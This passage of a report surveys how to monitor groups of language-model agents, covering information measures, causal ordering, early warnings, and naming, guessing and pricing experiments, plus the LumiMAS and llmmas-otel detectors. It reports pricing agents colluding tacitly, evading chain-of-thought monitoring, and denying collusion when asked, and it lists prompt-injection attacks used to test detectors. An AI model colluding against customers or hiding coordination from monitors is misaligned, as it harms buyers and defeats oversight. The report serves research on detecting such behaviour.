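The bottom row shows a weakness of the O-information, which is zero even though the agents are strongly dependent, because redundancy and synergy cancel out. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) makes this criticism of co-information, which is the same measure for three variables. The paper favours partial information decomposition, a method from Williams and Beer that calculates the redundant, unique and synergistic parts separately. But Rosas and colleagues point out that researchers do not agree on how to calculate the parts, and that the number of terms grows extremely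 fast as variables are added.

Rosas and colleagues tested O-information on Baroque music scores, and other researchers have since applied similar measures to groups of language models. These measures need a lot of data. Ten agents that each bid or stay out have 1,024 possible joint outcomes. Even if the agents act independently and each bids half the time, about 38% of those outcomes will not appear in 1,000 auctions, and the gaps will make a simple estimate show dependence that does not exist.

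A high value also does not prove wrongdoing. A planner and its workers, for example, depend on one another by design. The value is more useful when compared with the deployment's baseline, the range of values produced when the deployment behaves as intended.

### What a total hides

An organisation can also make the opposite mistake and keep only group totals. Control theory has an exact test for whether a total is enough. In the simplest version, a system's state is a list of numbers x that changes by a fixed rule, x(t+1) = Ax(t), and an instrument records y(t) = Cx(t), where A and C are matrices (tables of numbers). The system is observable if someone who knows A and C can work out the starting state from the recordings. When the state has two numbers and the instrument records one total, C and CA are each a row of two numbers. The system is not observable if one row is a multiple of the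 other.

If two agents each work through their own backlog of tasks, halving it every minute, and a dashboard shows only the total, then C is the row (1, 1) and CA is (0.5, 0.5), which is half of C. The rank, meaning the number of rows that add something new, is one, but there are two unknown backlogs. The dashboard shows 40, then 20, then 10 whether the agents start with 30 and 10 tasks or with 20 each, and waiting longer will not distinguish the two cases.

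The outcome changes if the agents work at different speeds. Suppose the other agent's backlog falls to a quarter of its size each minute. The rows are now (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.25), so the rank is two. The dashboard shows 40 and then 17.5, and only starting backlogs of 30 and 10 fit both readings.

Passing the test may not help much in practice. If one backlog falls to 50% each minute and the other to 49%, the system is observable. But starting backlogs of 30 and 10 give a total of 19.9 at the second reading, while 20 and 20 give 19.8, so a small measurement error would hide the difference. Agents that run on the same model and do similar work may well behave this similarly.

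Nobody has equations like these for agents built on language models, so engineers cannot run the test on a real deployment. The test is still a good reason not to rely on totals alone. A dashboard may show that activity has doubled but not whether one agent or all of them caused it. In the auction example, a count of bids would reveal the parity rule, because the count would never be one or three, but it would not identify which agents bid.

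### Which agent could have influenced which

Measures of dependence do not show which variable influences which. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) notes that in the parity example, any two variables determine the third. A reviewer with only a table of bids therefore cannot tell whether C follows A and B, A follows B and C, or an outside program is instructing all three.

The order of events can rule out some of these explanations. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined what it means for one event to have "happened before" another when several computer processes exchange messages. For agent runs, the definition has three parts:

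- If two events belong to the same run, the earlier one happened before the later one.
- Sending a message happened before receiving it.
- If a happened before b, and b happened before c, then a happened before c.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Lamport explains that if one event happened before another, it could have causally affected it. If agent C placed its bid before any message from A or B could have reached it, C was not responding to their bids. Without knowing this order, a reviewer who finds that two agents' actions match cannot tell whether either agent influenced the other, or which one did.

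Ordinary timestamps are unreliable because the clocks on different machines disagree. In the laptop example, worker B read the shared notes two seconds after worker A finished writing them. If worker B's clock were five seconds slow, the log would put the read three seconds before the end of the write, and a reviewer might wrongly conclude that B could not have copied A's price.

Lamport's solution was a logical clock, which is a counter. Each run raises its counter between events and attaches the current number to every message it sends. The recipient sets its own counter higher than the number it received. A cause always has a lower number than its effect, but a lower number does not prove causation, since event 4 in one run may have nothing to do with event 7 in another. Later, vector clocks removed this ambiguity by having each run keep a counter for every run in the system. They can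 add a lot of data to each message, because a deployment of 1,000 runs would have to attach 1,000 numbers to each one.

Lamport's definition covers only messages, not shared resources such as files. An engineer can treat writing a file as sending a message and reading it as receiving one, but only if the log records which version of the file each run read.

Even a perfect ordering of events shows only that one event could have influenced another. Worker B may have opened the notes and ignored them. The ordering also becomes less informative as agents communicate more. If a planner exchanges messages with every worker once a minute, almost anything one worker does could affect what any other worker does two minutes later.

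Some influence leaves no trace inside the system. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on another computer. The system may put the friend's request first because it has no record of the call. Lamport concludes that no method based only on events inside the system can guarantee the right order. Hidden communication between agents likewise limits what anyone can learn by reading their messages.

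### Early-warning signals

An organisation might be able to spot some kinds of trouble without tracing influence. Ecologists and climate scientists look for early-warning signals, which are statistical changes that can precede an abrupt shift in a system. The best-known is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point.

*Probabilistic early warning signals* describes the standard model, a first-order autoregressive process:

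X(t+1) = μ + φ(X(t) − μ) + ε(t)

X could be the number of tasks in a queue that many agents share. Its long-run average is μ, and ε is a random disturbance with standard deviation σ. The coefficient φ is the share of any deviation from μ that remains after one step. If the queue is ten tasks above its average, the expected excess after five steps is about 0.3 tasks when φ is 0.5 and 5.9 tasks when φ is 0.9.

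A higher φ also makes the queue more variable. Once the process has settled, its variance v is the same at every step, so v = φ²v + σ², which gives v = σ²/(1 − φ²). Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the variance from 1.33σ² to 5.26σ², and as φ approaches 1 the variance grows without limit.

Agents could cause such a change, for example, by resubmitting tasks that have waited too long. A long queue then leads to more resubmissions, which keep the queue long, so φ rises. Each resubmission looks sensible in the agent's own transcript, but the queue's variance may give warning before the queue gets out of control.

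A rise in variance can have other causes. If φ stays at 0.5 but the disturbances become about twice as large, the variance rises by the same amount. An engineer can check by measuring autocorrelation, the similarity between each value and the one before it, which in this model equals φ. But according to *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, autocorrelation also depends on how often readings are taken. If φ is 0.5 for readings a minute apart, it is about 0.89 for readings ten seconds apart, even though the queue has not changed. A team that starts logging more often could therefore trigger a false alarm.

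Ecologists have had mixed results with early warning signals. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, describes an experiment in which Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish in a Wisconsin lake. Variance and autocorrelation both rose as the lake approached its shift, as the theory predicts. But a later study by O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) is titled *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

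Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) explain part of the problem in *Early warning signals*. Some systems shift abruptly without slowing down first, and slowing down does not always lead to a shift. Financial markets may be among the systems that shift without slowing down. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* argues that financial meltdowns are not critical transitions of this kind, although rising variability could still signal systemic risk. Markets may be a closer comparison for agents than lakes are, because market participants also watch and respond to one another. An agent deployment could also shift without a gradual build-up, for example if an update changes the model behind every agent overnight.

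The signal may also be present but too faint to notice. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, analysed systems in which the recorded quantity mixes the part that is losing stability with stable fluctuations. These fluctuations can mask the signal until the system is very near the tipping point, so the absence of a warning does not mean that the system is safe. For example, if a dashboard adds the queue to unrelated activity with a variance of 100σ², the rise in the queue's variance from 1.33σ² to 5.26σ² increases the total variance by less than 4%.

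Time also limits early warning. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021), a laboratory study of sound waves driven by heat, found that faster changes in conditions gave less warning. Slow change can be difficult too, because estimating variance takes many observations. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, a study of ocean currents, calculates that close to the tipping point, a random disturbance would on average push the system past it in less time than the 50-year data window the study uses.

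Early-warning alarms, like classifiers, trade off missed events against false alarms. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends plotting this trade-off before relying on a signal, and finds that reliable detection can be difficult even in a best-case scenario.

Judging the signals only by past failures can make them seem more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and selected the runs that had collapsed by chance. Those runs can show the same statistical patterns as systems that are approaching one. A company that examines its queue only after an outage could make this mistake, so it should also check how often the same pattern appeared in weeks when nothing went wrong.

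### Feedback and the types of emergence

In the queue example, the danger comes from feedback. The agents lengthen the queue, and the long queue changes what the agents do. Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* distinguishes four types of emergence, mainly by this kind of feedback loop, and Darius and colleagues use these types in their Fraunhofer study.

| Type | Feedback from the whole to its parts | Example in the Fraunhofer study |
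|---|---|---|
| I: simple | None | A mechanical watch; waves on water |
| II: weak, stable | Reinforcing and restraining effects balance | People correct AI-written web pages before models train on them |
| II: weak, unstable | Effects of only one kind, usually reinforcing | Models train on one another's uncorrected errors |
| III: multiple | Many loops, sometimes acting at different speeds | Opinion groups on social media |
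| IV: strong | Entirely new systems on several levels | Life and culture |

Darius and colleagues conclude that types II and III matter for AI agents. They consider type IV out of scope and argue that type I does not arise among interacting intelligent agents. Their dismissal of type I seems too quick, because the 500 shopping agents that react to the same price drop can empty a shop without any feedback. The shop's owner would still want to know about such agents even if they don't count as interacting.

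*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) expresses the distinction between types I and II in equations. In type I, the change in an agent's state depends on its own state, outside instructions and time. In type II, it also depends on the states of the other agents. According to the study, the classification depends mostly on internal dynamics that are often hidden, so two observers with different records might classify the same group differently.

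The typology is useful for monitoring mainly because it directs attention to the return path, which measures such as total correlation do not reveal. The shopping agents' purchases are strongly correlated whether the agents all react to one discount or drive the price up by buying. To tell these cases apart, an engineer needs to record the price each agent received before it bought and how earlier purchases had changed that price.

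The loops' speeds also matter. In one variety of type III, reinforcing feedback acts quickly and restraining feedback acts slowly. For example, purchases might prompt more purchases for an hour, then stop as the agents reach their spending limits. A monitor that examined only ten minutes of data during that hour would detect only growth. Darius and colleagues treat feedback as necessary but not sufficient for emergence. They say that the structure indicates what form an effect might take but does not make the effect itself predictable.

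### When individual records are enough

The case against single-agent monitoring assumes that the monitor judges each record by itself, which isn't mathematically necessary. If the three bidding agents' logs all include the auction number, anyone can match them by auction and rebuild the table that shows the parity rule. Individual records contain the joint pattern if they include the relevant actions and share identifiers and reliable clocks.

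Without the auction numbers, one missing log entry is enough to hide the pattern. If agent C's log is missing an early entry, every later entry moves up one place, so C's bid in auction 51 lines up with A's and B's bids in auction 50. From the missing entry onward, the three columns look independent and their total correlation falls to zero.

Separate records cannot show collective behaviour because the links between them are missing and they are analysed separately. It is still disputed whether comparing them finds enough to justify the effort.

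The links are hardest to supply where nobody expected them. Darius and colleagues cite John Rushby, who identified two ways safe components can form an unsafe system. The components may interact in a way nobody anticipated, or they may behave unexpectedly along a known route. Identifiers on handovers help with the known routes, but not if two agents share a cache that their engineers thought was separate. To catch that, the engineers would have to record reads and writes before they knew which resource mattered.

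## Experiments on groups of language-model agents

The bidding example was designed so that the agents' parity rule is invisible in separate records. Researchers have had groups of language-model agents play simple games in the laboratory to find out whether they produce joint patterns that nobody designed. An experimenter can restart the same group many times and change one condition at a time, which the operator of a live deployment usually can't.

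### Telling coordination from similarity

Agents that run on the same model often act alike without influencing one another. They coordinate only if what one agent does depends on what another does. A high rate of agreement can come from either similarity or coordination.

Suppose agents A and B each choose supplier X or supplier Y, and an experimenter runs the pair 100 times. For a shuffled control, the experimenter matches A's choice in each run with B's choice in the next run. Agents in different runs never interact, so any agreement between the matched choices comes from their shared model and instructions.

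| How the agents behave | A picks X | B picks X | Real partners agree | Shuffled partners agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both prefer X and have no contact | 90% | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| Both prefer X and B copies A | 90% | 90% | 100% | 82% |
| B picks whichever supplier A did not | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Two unconnected agents that each choose the same one of two suppliers 90% of the time will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so agreement at that level is not evidence of coordination. When B avoids A's supplier, coordination lowers agreement below 82%.

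Real partners can agree more often than shuffled ones without influencing each other. For example, if supplier X's website is down during one run, both agents will choose Y, and pairing agents from different runs removes this agreement. A no-interaction control can rule out such shared events as the cause. The experimenter gives both agents the same inputs but cuts the link between them, then checks whether they still agree. This control requires a new run, whereas an operator can shuffle existing logs.

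### A convention that no agent preferred

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies how groups settle on a name, using a no-interaction control. In the main experiments, 24 agents play the naming game. The software repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt contains its last five interactions and describes a game with one partner, without mentioning a wider group. Nothing rewards the group for agreeing as a whole.

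Groups of agents choosing from ten letters settled on a single letter with all four models tested. Most groups did so within fifteen population-wide rounds of play, but those running on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

One agent's transcript would show it repeatedly matching its partner on the same letter. If the transcript also identified the partners, a reader would see that several agents used that letter, which would be good evidence of a convention. Without partner identifiers, the same transcript could come from just two agents that had settled into a habit.

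The letter a group settles on is harder to explain. When agents could pick any letter of the alphabet, groups settled on A, but agents with no history already chose A overwhelmingly, so the groups agreed because their agents were similar. When agents could pick only Q or M, those with no history showed no significant preference, yet most groups settled on M.

| Model | Lone agents that pick M | Groups that settle on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
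|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The result for Claude is weak evidence of collective bias, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. Llama 3 groups choosing between F and J settled on F in 24 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. Collective bias is well established for some combinations of model and letters but not for all.

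The evidence for this bias comes from tallying the outcomes of 40 restarted groups and comparing them with the choices of agents that had not yet interacted. Neither a transcript nor the complete records of one group could show it, because a group that settles on M looks the same whether M was certain to win or had an even chance.

The researchers traced the bias to how agents respond to their history. After a match, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always kept the same letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. These habits were the same for Q and M, so no bias appeared until the third interaction. Agents that had failed first with M and then with Q chose M 84.8% of the time, whereas agents that had failed in the reverse order chose Q only 45.1% of the time. This small advantage for M then grew, because agents that met M more often also succeeded with it more often.

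The committed agents in the table always used the other letter. A monitor that read their transcripts could easily spot them, because they kept choosing a letter that lost them points. The agents they converted would look ordinary, since each was only adapting to its recent partners. Llama 3.1 groups that started with Q moved to M without any committed agents.

Groups still showed a bias towards one option when the instructions were written as a narrative or as bullet points, and when random strings replaced the letters. The bias also appeared in a version of Llama 3.1 without the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

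### A dispute about what the agents already knew

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the agents might be repeating material about such games from their training data. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave repetition as the best move after a match. Fewer predicted that the whole group would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also argued that a rule in the simulation code makes agreement trivial by narrowing an agent's options to the last matched word.

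*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the original team, argues that the rule is a standard part of the game and can hinder wider agreement, because different pairs may settle on different words. The team also asked the models whether they were playing one opponent or a whole population. Every model said one opponent, so the models were probably not applying research on populations.

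The objection is stronger against convergence than against collective bias. A model's training data may well have included the finding that players of such games end up agreeing, but that would not explain why they agree on M. For an operator, whether the behaviour will recur matters more than its source, since agents that learned to converge from training data will still do so. The source matters more for predicting what agents will do in unfamiliar situations. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing agents in an entirely new game, although they admit that inventing a useful one is difficult.

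### Group size

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, extended the work to 11 pairs of words and four other sets of agents, based on Qwen, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The team ran 1,000 simulations for each combination in groups of 24. Interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created a new one. Which word a group preferred also depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his", although single agents on all four had nearly the same starting preference.

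Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words, and about 10,000 for another. In one case, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". A company that tested three agents and then deployed thirty could therefore see the opposite of what its test showed.

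To simulate such large groups, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew the agents' moves from those probabilities instead of calling a model for every move. They checked that this closely matched simulations with live models.

Flint and colleagues could predict the behaviour of a large group from equations that use only one agent's responses, so the bias would not count as emergent under the stricter "cannot deduce" definition. A developer could in principle find the bias by testing a single model, but would have to test how it responds to different histories as well as its first choice. With two words and a memory of five interactions, there are 1,365 possible histories, including the shorter ones at the start, and with ten words there are more than ten billion. An agent that reads web pages and writes code has far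 too many possible histories to test this way.

Later studies have varied the game. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) placed 16 agents on eight different networks, in which each agent coordinated only with its neighbours, and checked their first-round choices for existing preferences. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses the response probabilities from Flint and colleagues, so it cannot independently check them. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) warns that any wording can bias an agent's answers. It also cites a parallel study in which rewording the prompt changed the agents' individual tendencies but left the overall pattern much the same.

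### A guessing game without communication

Agents succeed in the naming game by acting alike, but in the game used in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), acting alike usually leads to failure. Ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round they all learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They do not see one another's guesses or know how many agents are playing.

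If all ten agents reason identically, they make the same guess, and their total is always a multiple of ten. When the target is 253, they can reach 250 or 260 but never 253, so they keep overshooting and undershooting. To hit the target, some agents must guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received the rules and advice to keep halving the range. In the persona condition, each agent also had an invented identity, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin. In the third condition, agents had personas and instructions to think about what others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

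The groups' success rates did not differ significantly between conditions, so a dashboard of results would not have revealed a difference. Riedl needed every agent's guess from every round to find one. One measure tested for synergy, meaning that two agents' current guesses together provided information about their next guesses that neither provided alone. About 32% of groups showed significant synergy.

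A second measure tested whether the group's total error predicted its own next value better than the agents' separate guesses did. Only about 3.5% of groups passed the 5% significance threshold, fewer than expected by chance, but the result was highly significant when Riedl pooled the evidence from all the groups. A pooled test can detect a slight tendency across hundreds of groups or respond to a few extreme ones, but an operator with only one deployment cannot use it.

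### When the choice of control changes the answer

Riedl used two kinds of shuffle. The first swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the group's total the same but removes any lasting role, such as one agent always guessing high. The second reorders the rounds to break the connection between what agents do at one time and what they do later.

The paper's main text describes the rearrangement of rounds as disrupting the alignment between agents while preserving each agent's own behaviour over time. The appendix instead describes moving blocks of rounds together for all agents, which would keep their simultaneous guesses aligned. Moving the blocks together can test whether a pattern depends on the order of events, but it cannot remove similarity between agents acting at the same moment.

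Shared feedback can also make agents look coordinated when they are not. When all ten agents receive the feedback "too high", they all lower their guesses, even if none of them responds to the others. Riedl therefore built a baseline from simple programs that search by halving the range and do not coordinate. Subtracting this baseline leaves the behaviour that shared feedback does not explain.

The table gives p-values for synergy between pairs of agents, with the guesses sorted into three levels. A low p-value means chance alone would rarely produce a result that strong.

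| What the analysis removes | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trends over time | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Behaviour of the simple search programs | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

When steady trends are removed, the plain and persona groups appear to coordinate and the third condition does not. When the search programs are the baseline, the pattern reverses. Riedl trusts the second analysis more and attributes the p-value of 0.991 to a method with little power to detect an effect. This is reasonable because the search programs fit the task better than a straight-line trend does. But a p-value of 0.025 is modest evidence when it is the best of three results, and a simple correction for three tests would require a p-value below 0.017. A monitoring team that tried several controls and reported the most striking result could easily mislead itself.

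Other measures give stronger evidence for the third condition. The guesses of three agents together helped predict the group's next error only in that condition. Adding a third agent to the most informative pair barely improved the prediction, so comparing agents in pairs would have caught most of the pattern. This is encouraging, given that pairs reveal nothing in the parity example. However, Riedl had too little data to test for patterns that require four or more agents.

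This coordination may also have been specified, because the prompt in the third condition told agents to complement the group. The experiment therefore partly shows that agents can follow such an instruction without communicating.

Individual transcripts contained some clues to the group's behaviour. In the third condition, one agent wrote that its guess of 8 would cover the lower part if others went higher, which shows that it was trying to complement the group but not whether it succeeded. Agents on Qwen3, a reasoning model, often wrote that the group was "oscillating", which they could recognise because the feedback described the whole group. A reader could therefore detect that failure from a single transcript. Some of these agents then kept reconsidering without ever producing a guess, until Riedl added an instruction to repeat their last guess when this happened.

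The results only partly carried over to other models. Synergy between pairs was significant in the pooled tests for all four additional models, but the pooled test based on the group's error was significant only for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3, not for Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 8B. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) nevertheless uses Riedl's experiment to argue that researchers should test claims of emergence with information decomposition, because many assume that a team that outperforms one agent must be more than the sum of its parts.

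### Agents that set prices

Experiments in which agents act as sellers come closer to a harm that an outsider would care about. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents compete in a simulated market for 300 periods. Each agent knew its own costs, sales and profits, and both sellers' prices for the past 100 periods. It could leave itself notes for the next period but could not exchange messages with its rival. It did not know how demand worked or that its rival was an AI.

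In this market, the competitive price is the one at which neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' combined profit. If each unit costs 1 to produce, the market's equations give these profits per period:

| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 22 | 22 |
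| Both charge 1.92, the monopoly price | 34 | 34 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.66 and seller 2 charges 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

A seller can earn more for one period by undercutting a rival that charges the monopoly price, so high prices last only if each seller expects retaliation or misses the opportunity.

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. In both, they told the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating with the rival. In the first, they also repeated that the agents should not undermine profitability. In the second, they noted that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Average prices over the last 50 periods were above the competitive level under both prompts. They were much higher under the first, where the sellers' combined profits came close to the monopoly maximum.

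Either agent's transcript would contain both sellers' prices, so joining the records adds little here. But a reader would not know the competitive price. Fish and colleagues could calculate it because they had written the demand equations, but to someone without them, 1.92 may look like an ordinary price for something that costs 1 to make.

The agents' written reasoning would not have settled the matter either. Their plans contained 88,419 sentences across all runs, and only 239 mentioned a price war. Most of those expressed a wish to avoid one, which a seller that was not colluding might also want. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues more generally that chain-of-thought monitoring cannot detect collusion between pricing agents of this kind. Asking the model directly is no better. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it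 would not.

### Whether the sellers were responding to each other

High prices could result from similarity alone, since two copies of a model that tends not to cut prices would both charge too much even if neither responded to the other. Fish and colleagues tested for a response by measuring how each agent's price followed its rival's. Under the first prompt, when the rival's price was 10 cents lower in one period, the agent's price was about 1 cent lower in the next, controlling for the agent's own previous price. Under the second prompt, the difference was about 0.2 cents, and the evidence was weaker.

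The researchers also rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the next price by 0.039 on average, about a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Inserting sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The written plans therefore influence prices, so there is some reason to monitor them.

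Both effects are small, so similarity between the agents could still explain much of the overcharging. A stricter test would replay one agent against prices recorded in a different run, so that the rival could not react. If the agent's prices stayed just as high, the agents would not need to interact to overcharge. Customers would pay the same either way, but the remedy would differ, because separating the agents would not help if each overcharges by itself.

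### Newer models and different instructions

A revision from August 2026 extends the results to GPT-5.2, a much newer model. Fish and colleagues report that the pattern also holds when demand is noisy, when one product is more popular than the other and when the sellers use different kinds of pricing agent. They found similar behaviour in first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid.

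*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) puts more emphasis on what weakens collusion. Pairs of identical agents that cared about future profits kept prices high, including when they ran on a recent commercial model, but differences between the agents weakened the effect. A difference in model size alone weakened it only slightly. The two studies are compatible, since an effect can weaken without disappearing, but they suggest different levels of risk in a market where sellers use many different systems.

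The same study added an instruction to avoid collusion that did not explain how to do so. Prices fell to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to the cost of production and below the competitive level. The agents seem to have overcorrected, which suggests that the instruction changed how each one set prices as well as stopping them from cooperating. Adding one sentence to a prompt can therefore make an earlier monitoring baseline useless.

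In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automated process rewrote the agents' instructions to increase profit. Agents with ordinary prompts colluded only on average, and their prices were unstable. Agents with the optimised prompts held prices steady and shared profits more evenly, including in markets new to them. The process kept whatever wording was profitable, and no person asked for collusion. A reviewer would need the prompt history as well as the prices to work out what had happened.

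All these sellers could influence each other only through the market. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 test by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents in simulated businesses, in which agents could also communicate in other ways and did so to collude. Coordination through prices alone is harder to detect than collusion by message, but it may also be less robust, given how much it changes when a sentence in the prompt changes.

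### From the laboratory to a deployment

The researchers all knew in advance what to measure, whether it was the final letter, the sum of the guesses compared with a target, or prices compared with the competitive price of 1.47. An operator may not know which of thousands of recorded quantities matters, and testing more of them will turn up more patterns by chance.

Being able to restart the group is an equally large advantage for experimenters. If each group has a 65% chance of settling on one of two options, as Claude's groups may have had, an experimenter needs about 85 groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. A company that runs a purchasing system once would see it settle on one supplier, but couldn't tell whether another run would have settled on a different one. It could rerun the system in a test environment, but the naming-game results suggest that the copy would need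 the same model, wording and number of agents.

The games are also much simpler than real work. The main experiments used two, ten or 24 agents, mostly running on models released between 2023 and 2025, and the largest populations were simulated from stored probabilities. The agents' memory was limited to a short history or their own notes, and they had no file, cache or tool that another agent could change. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about influence through shared resources, which is the hardest kind to trace in ordinary records.

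This simplicity could bias the results in either direction. Agents in a real deployment have more ways and more time to influence one another, which could make coordination easier. But they also have different tasks, different instructions and often different models, and such differences weakened collusion in the pricing experiments. An organisation that runs hundreds of copies of one model with nearly identical prompts is closer to the laboratory conditions than one that buys its agents from several suppliers.

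## Tests of tools that detect faults and anomalies in multi-agent runs

An operator who cannot restart a group of agents has to work from its logs. Several research teams have built tools to search such logs. Most look for faults, such as an agent repeating the same search, or for anomalies, meaning runs that differ from earlier ones. A few look for hidden cooperation between agents.

### How LumiMAS works

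*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitoring system of the same name that evaluates a whole multi-agent run instead of each agent separately. The system first logs events, adding an entry whenever the application or an agent starts or finishes, an agent calls its model or a tool, or an error occurs. Entries for agents' actions name the agent and include details such as inputs, outputs, duration and the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes).

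LumiMAS then uses the log to summarise each agent's work in 35 numerical measures, including total time, longest pause, and the numbers of failed tool calls and repeated actions. It also converts each model reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents the reply's meaning, so that replies with similar meanings get similar lists.

The detector consists of autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to rebuild it. The team trained them on more than 2,000 normal runs of each application, so they rebuild normal runs well and unusual ones badly. LumiMAS raises an alarm if the difference between the original and the rebuilt version exceeds a threshold. One autoencoder handles the performance measures, another the meaning of the replies, and a third combines the compressed output of both. The first two process the steps in order, so an unusual sequence can raise an alarm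 even when each step is ordinary.

After an alarm, two more agents try to explain it. The first classifies the run as normal or as a type of failure. The second goes through the events to find the agent that first went wrong.

### How well LumiMAS performed

The team tested LumiMAS on small applications of three to five agents, such as a trip planner and a property adviser. Each test used 200 runs, half of them normal and half with a failure that the team had provoked. These are the results for the combined detector with GPT-4o mini behind the agents:

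| Type of failure | Accuracy | Failures caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94.1% | 94.2% | 6.0% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's request (three attacks) | 80.2% | 84.2% | 23.8% |
| Invented facts | 76.5% | 64.6% | 11.6% |
| Biased answers | 66.4% | 65.4% | 32.6% |
| False information planted in a database | 47.7% | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Average, counting each attack separately | 75.0% | 76.8% | 26.7% |

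Half of the runs were normal, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy. On the planted information, the combined detector did slightly worse than that, while the autoencoder for meaning reached 71.5% by itself. However, an operator would not know in advance which version to trust. Accuracy also varied between applications. On a second software platform, it was 99% for a story-writing team under one attack and 68% for a trip planner under the same kind of attack.

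LumiMAS took 0.057 seconds on average to reach a decision, while the fastest alternatives that used a language model took 8.4 seconds. But one of those alternatives, which used GPT-4o to check each agent's input and output, identified biased answers with 90.7% accuracy, clearly better than LumiMAS, which monitors the system as a whole.

As with classifiers, false alarms would far outnumber genuine ones in normal use. If 100 of 10,000 runs failed, LumiMAS would catch about 77 of them and raise about 2,640 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be genuine. According to Solomon and colleagues, the first explaining agent removes about 60% of false alarms. Even if that agent never dismissed a real failure, only about 7% of the remaining alarms would be genuine.

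Every failure in these tests began with a single agent or with its instructions or data. The tests therefore measure how well LumiMAS detects such faults from their effects on the run. They do not measure whether it would detect agents that coordinate while each behaves normally.

### Faults that engineers create on purpose

Testing a detector requires runs with known faults. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that produces them. It records a normal run as spans in the OpenTelemetry format, covering each agent's steps, messages, tool calls and model calls. An engineer then chooses a point in the run and a fault, such as a lost message, a shortened message or a tool timeout. The tool repeats the task with that fault and marks the affected span, so the engineer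 can compare the two traces step by step.

The team tested one-second delays on 30 programming tasks, running each task five times per condition. In a simple demonstration with a planner and a coder, delaying the planner's model call lengthened the whole run by about 1.05 seconds on average. Delaying the planner's message to the coder added 1.3 seconds.

The same two delays had a much larger effect in ChatDev, a system whose agents design, write and test software together, adding 48 and 59 seconds on average. The medians were only about 14 and 7 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for much of the averages. ChatDev can also approach the same task differently on each run, so the delays may not have caused all of the extra time.

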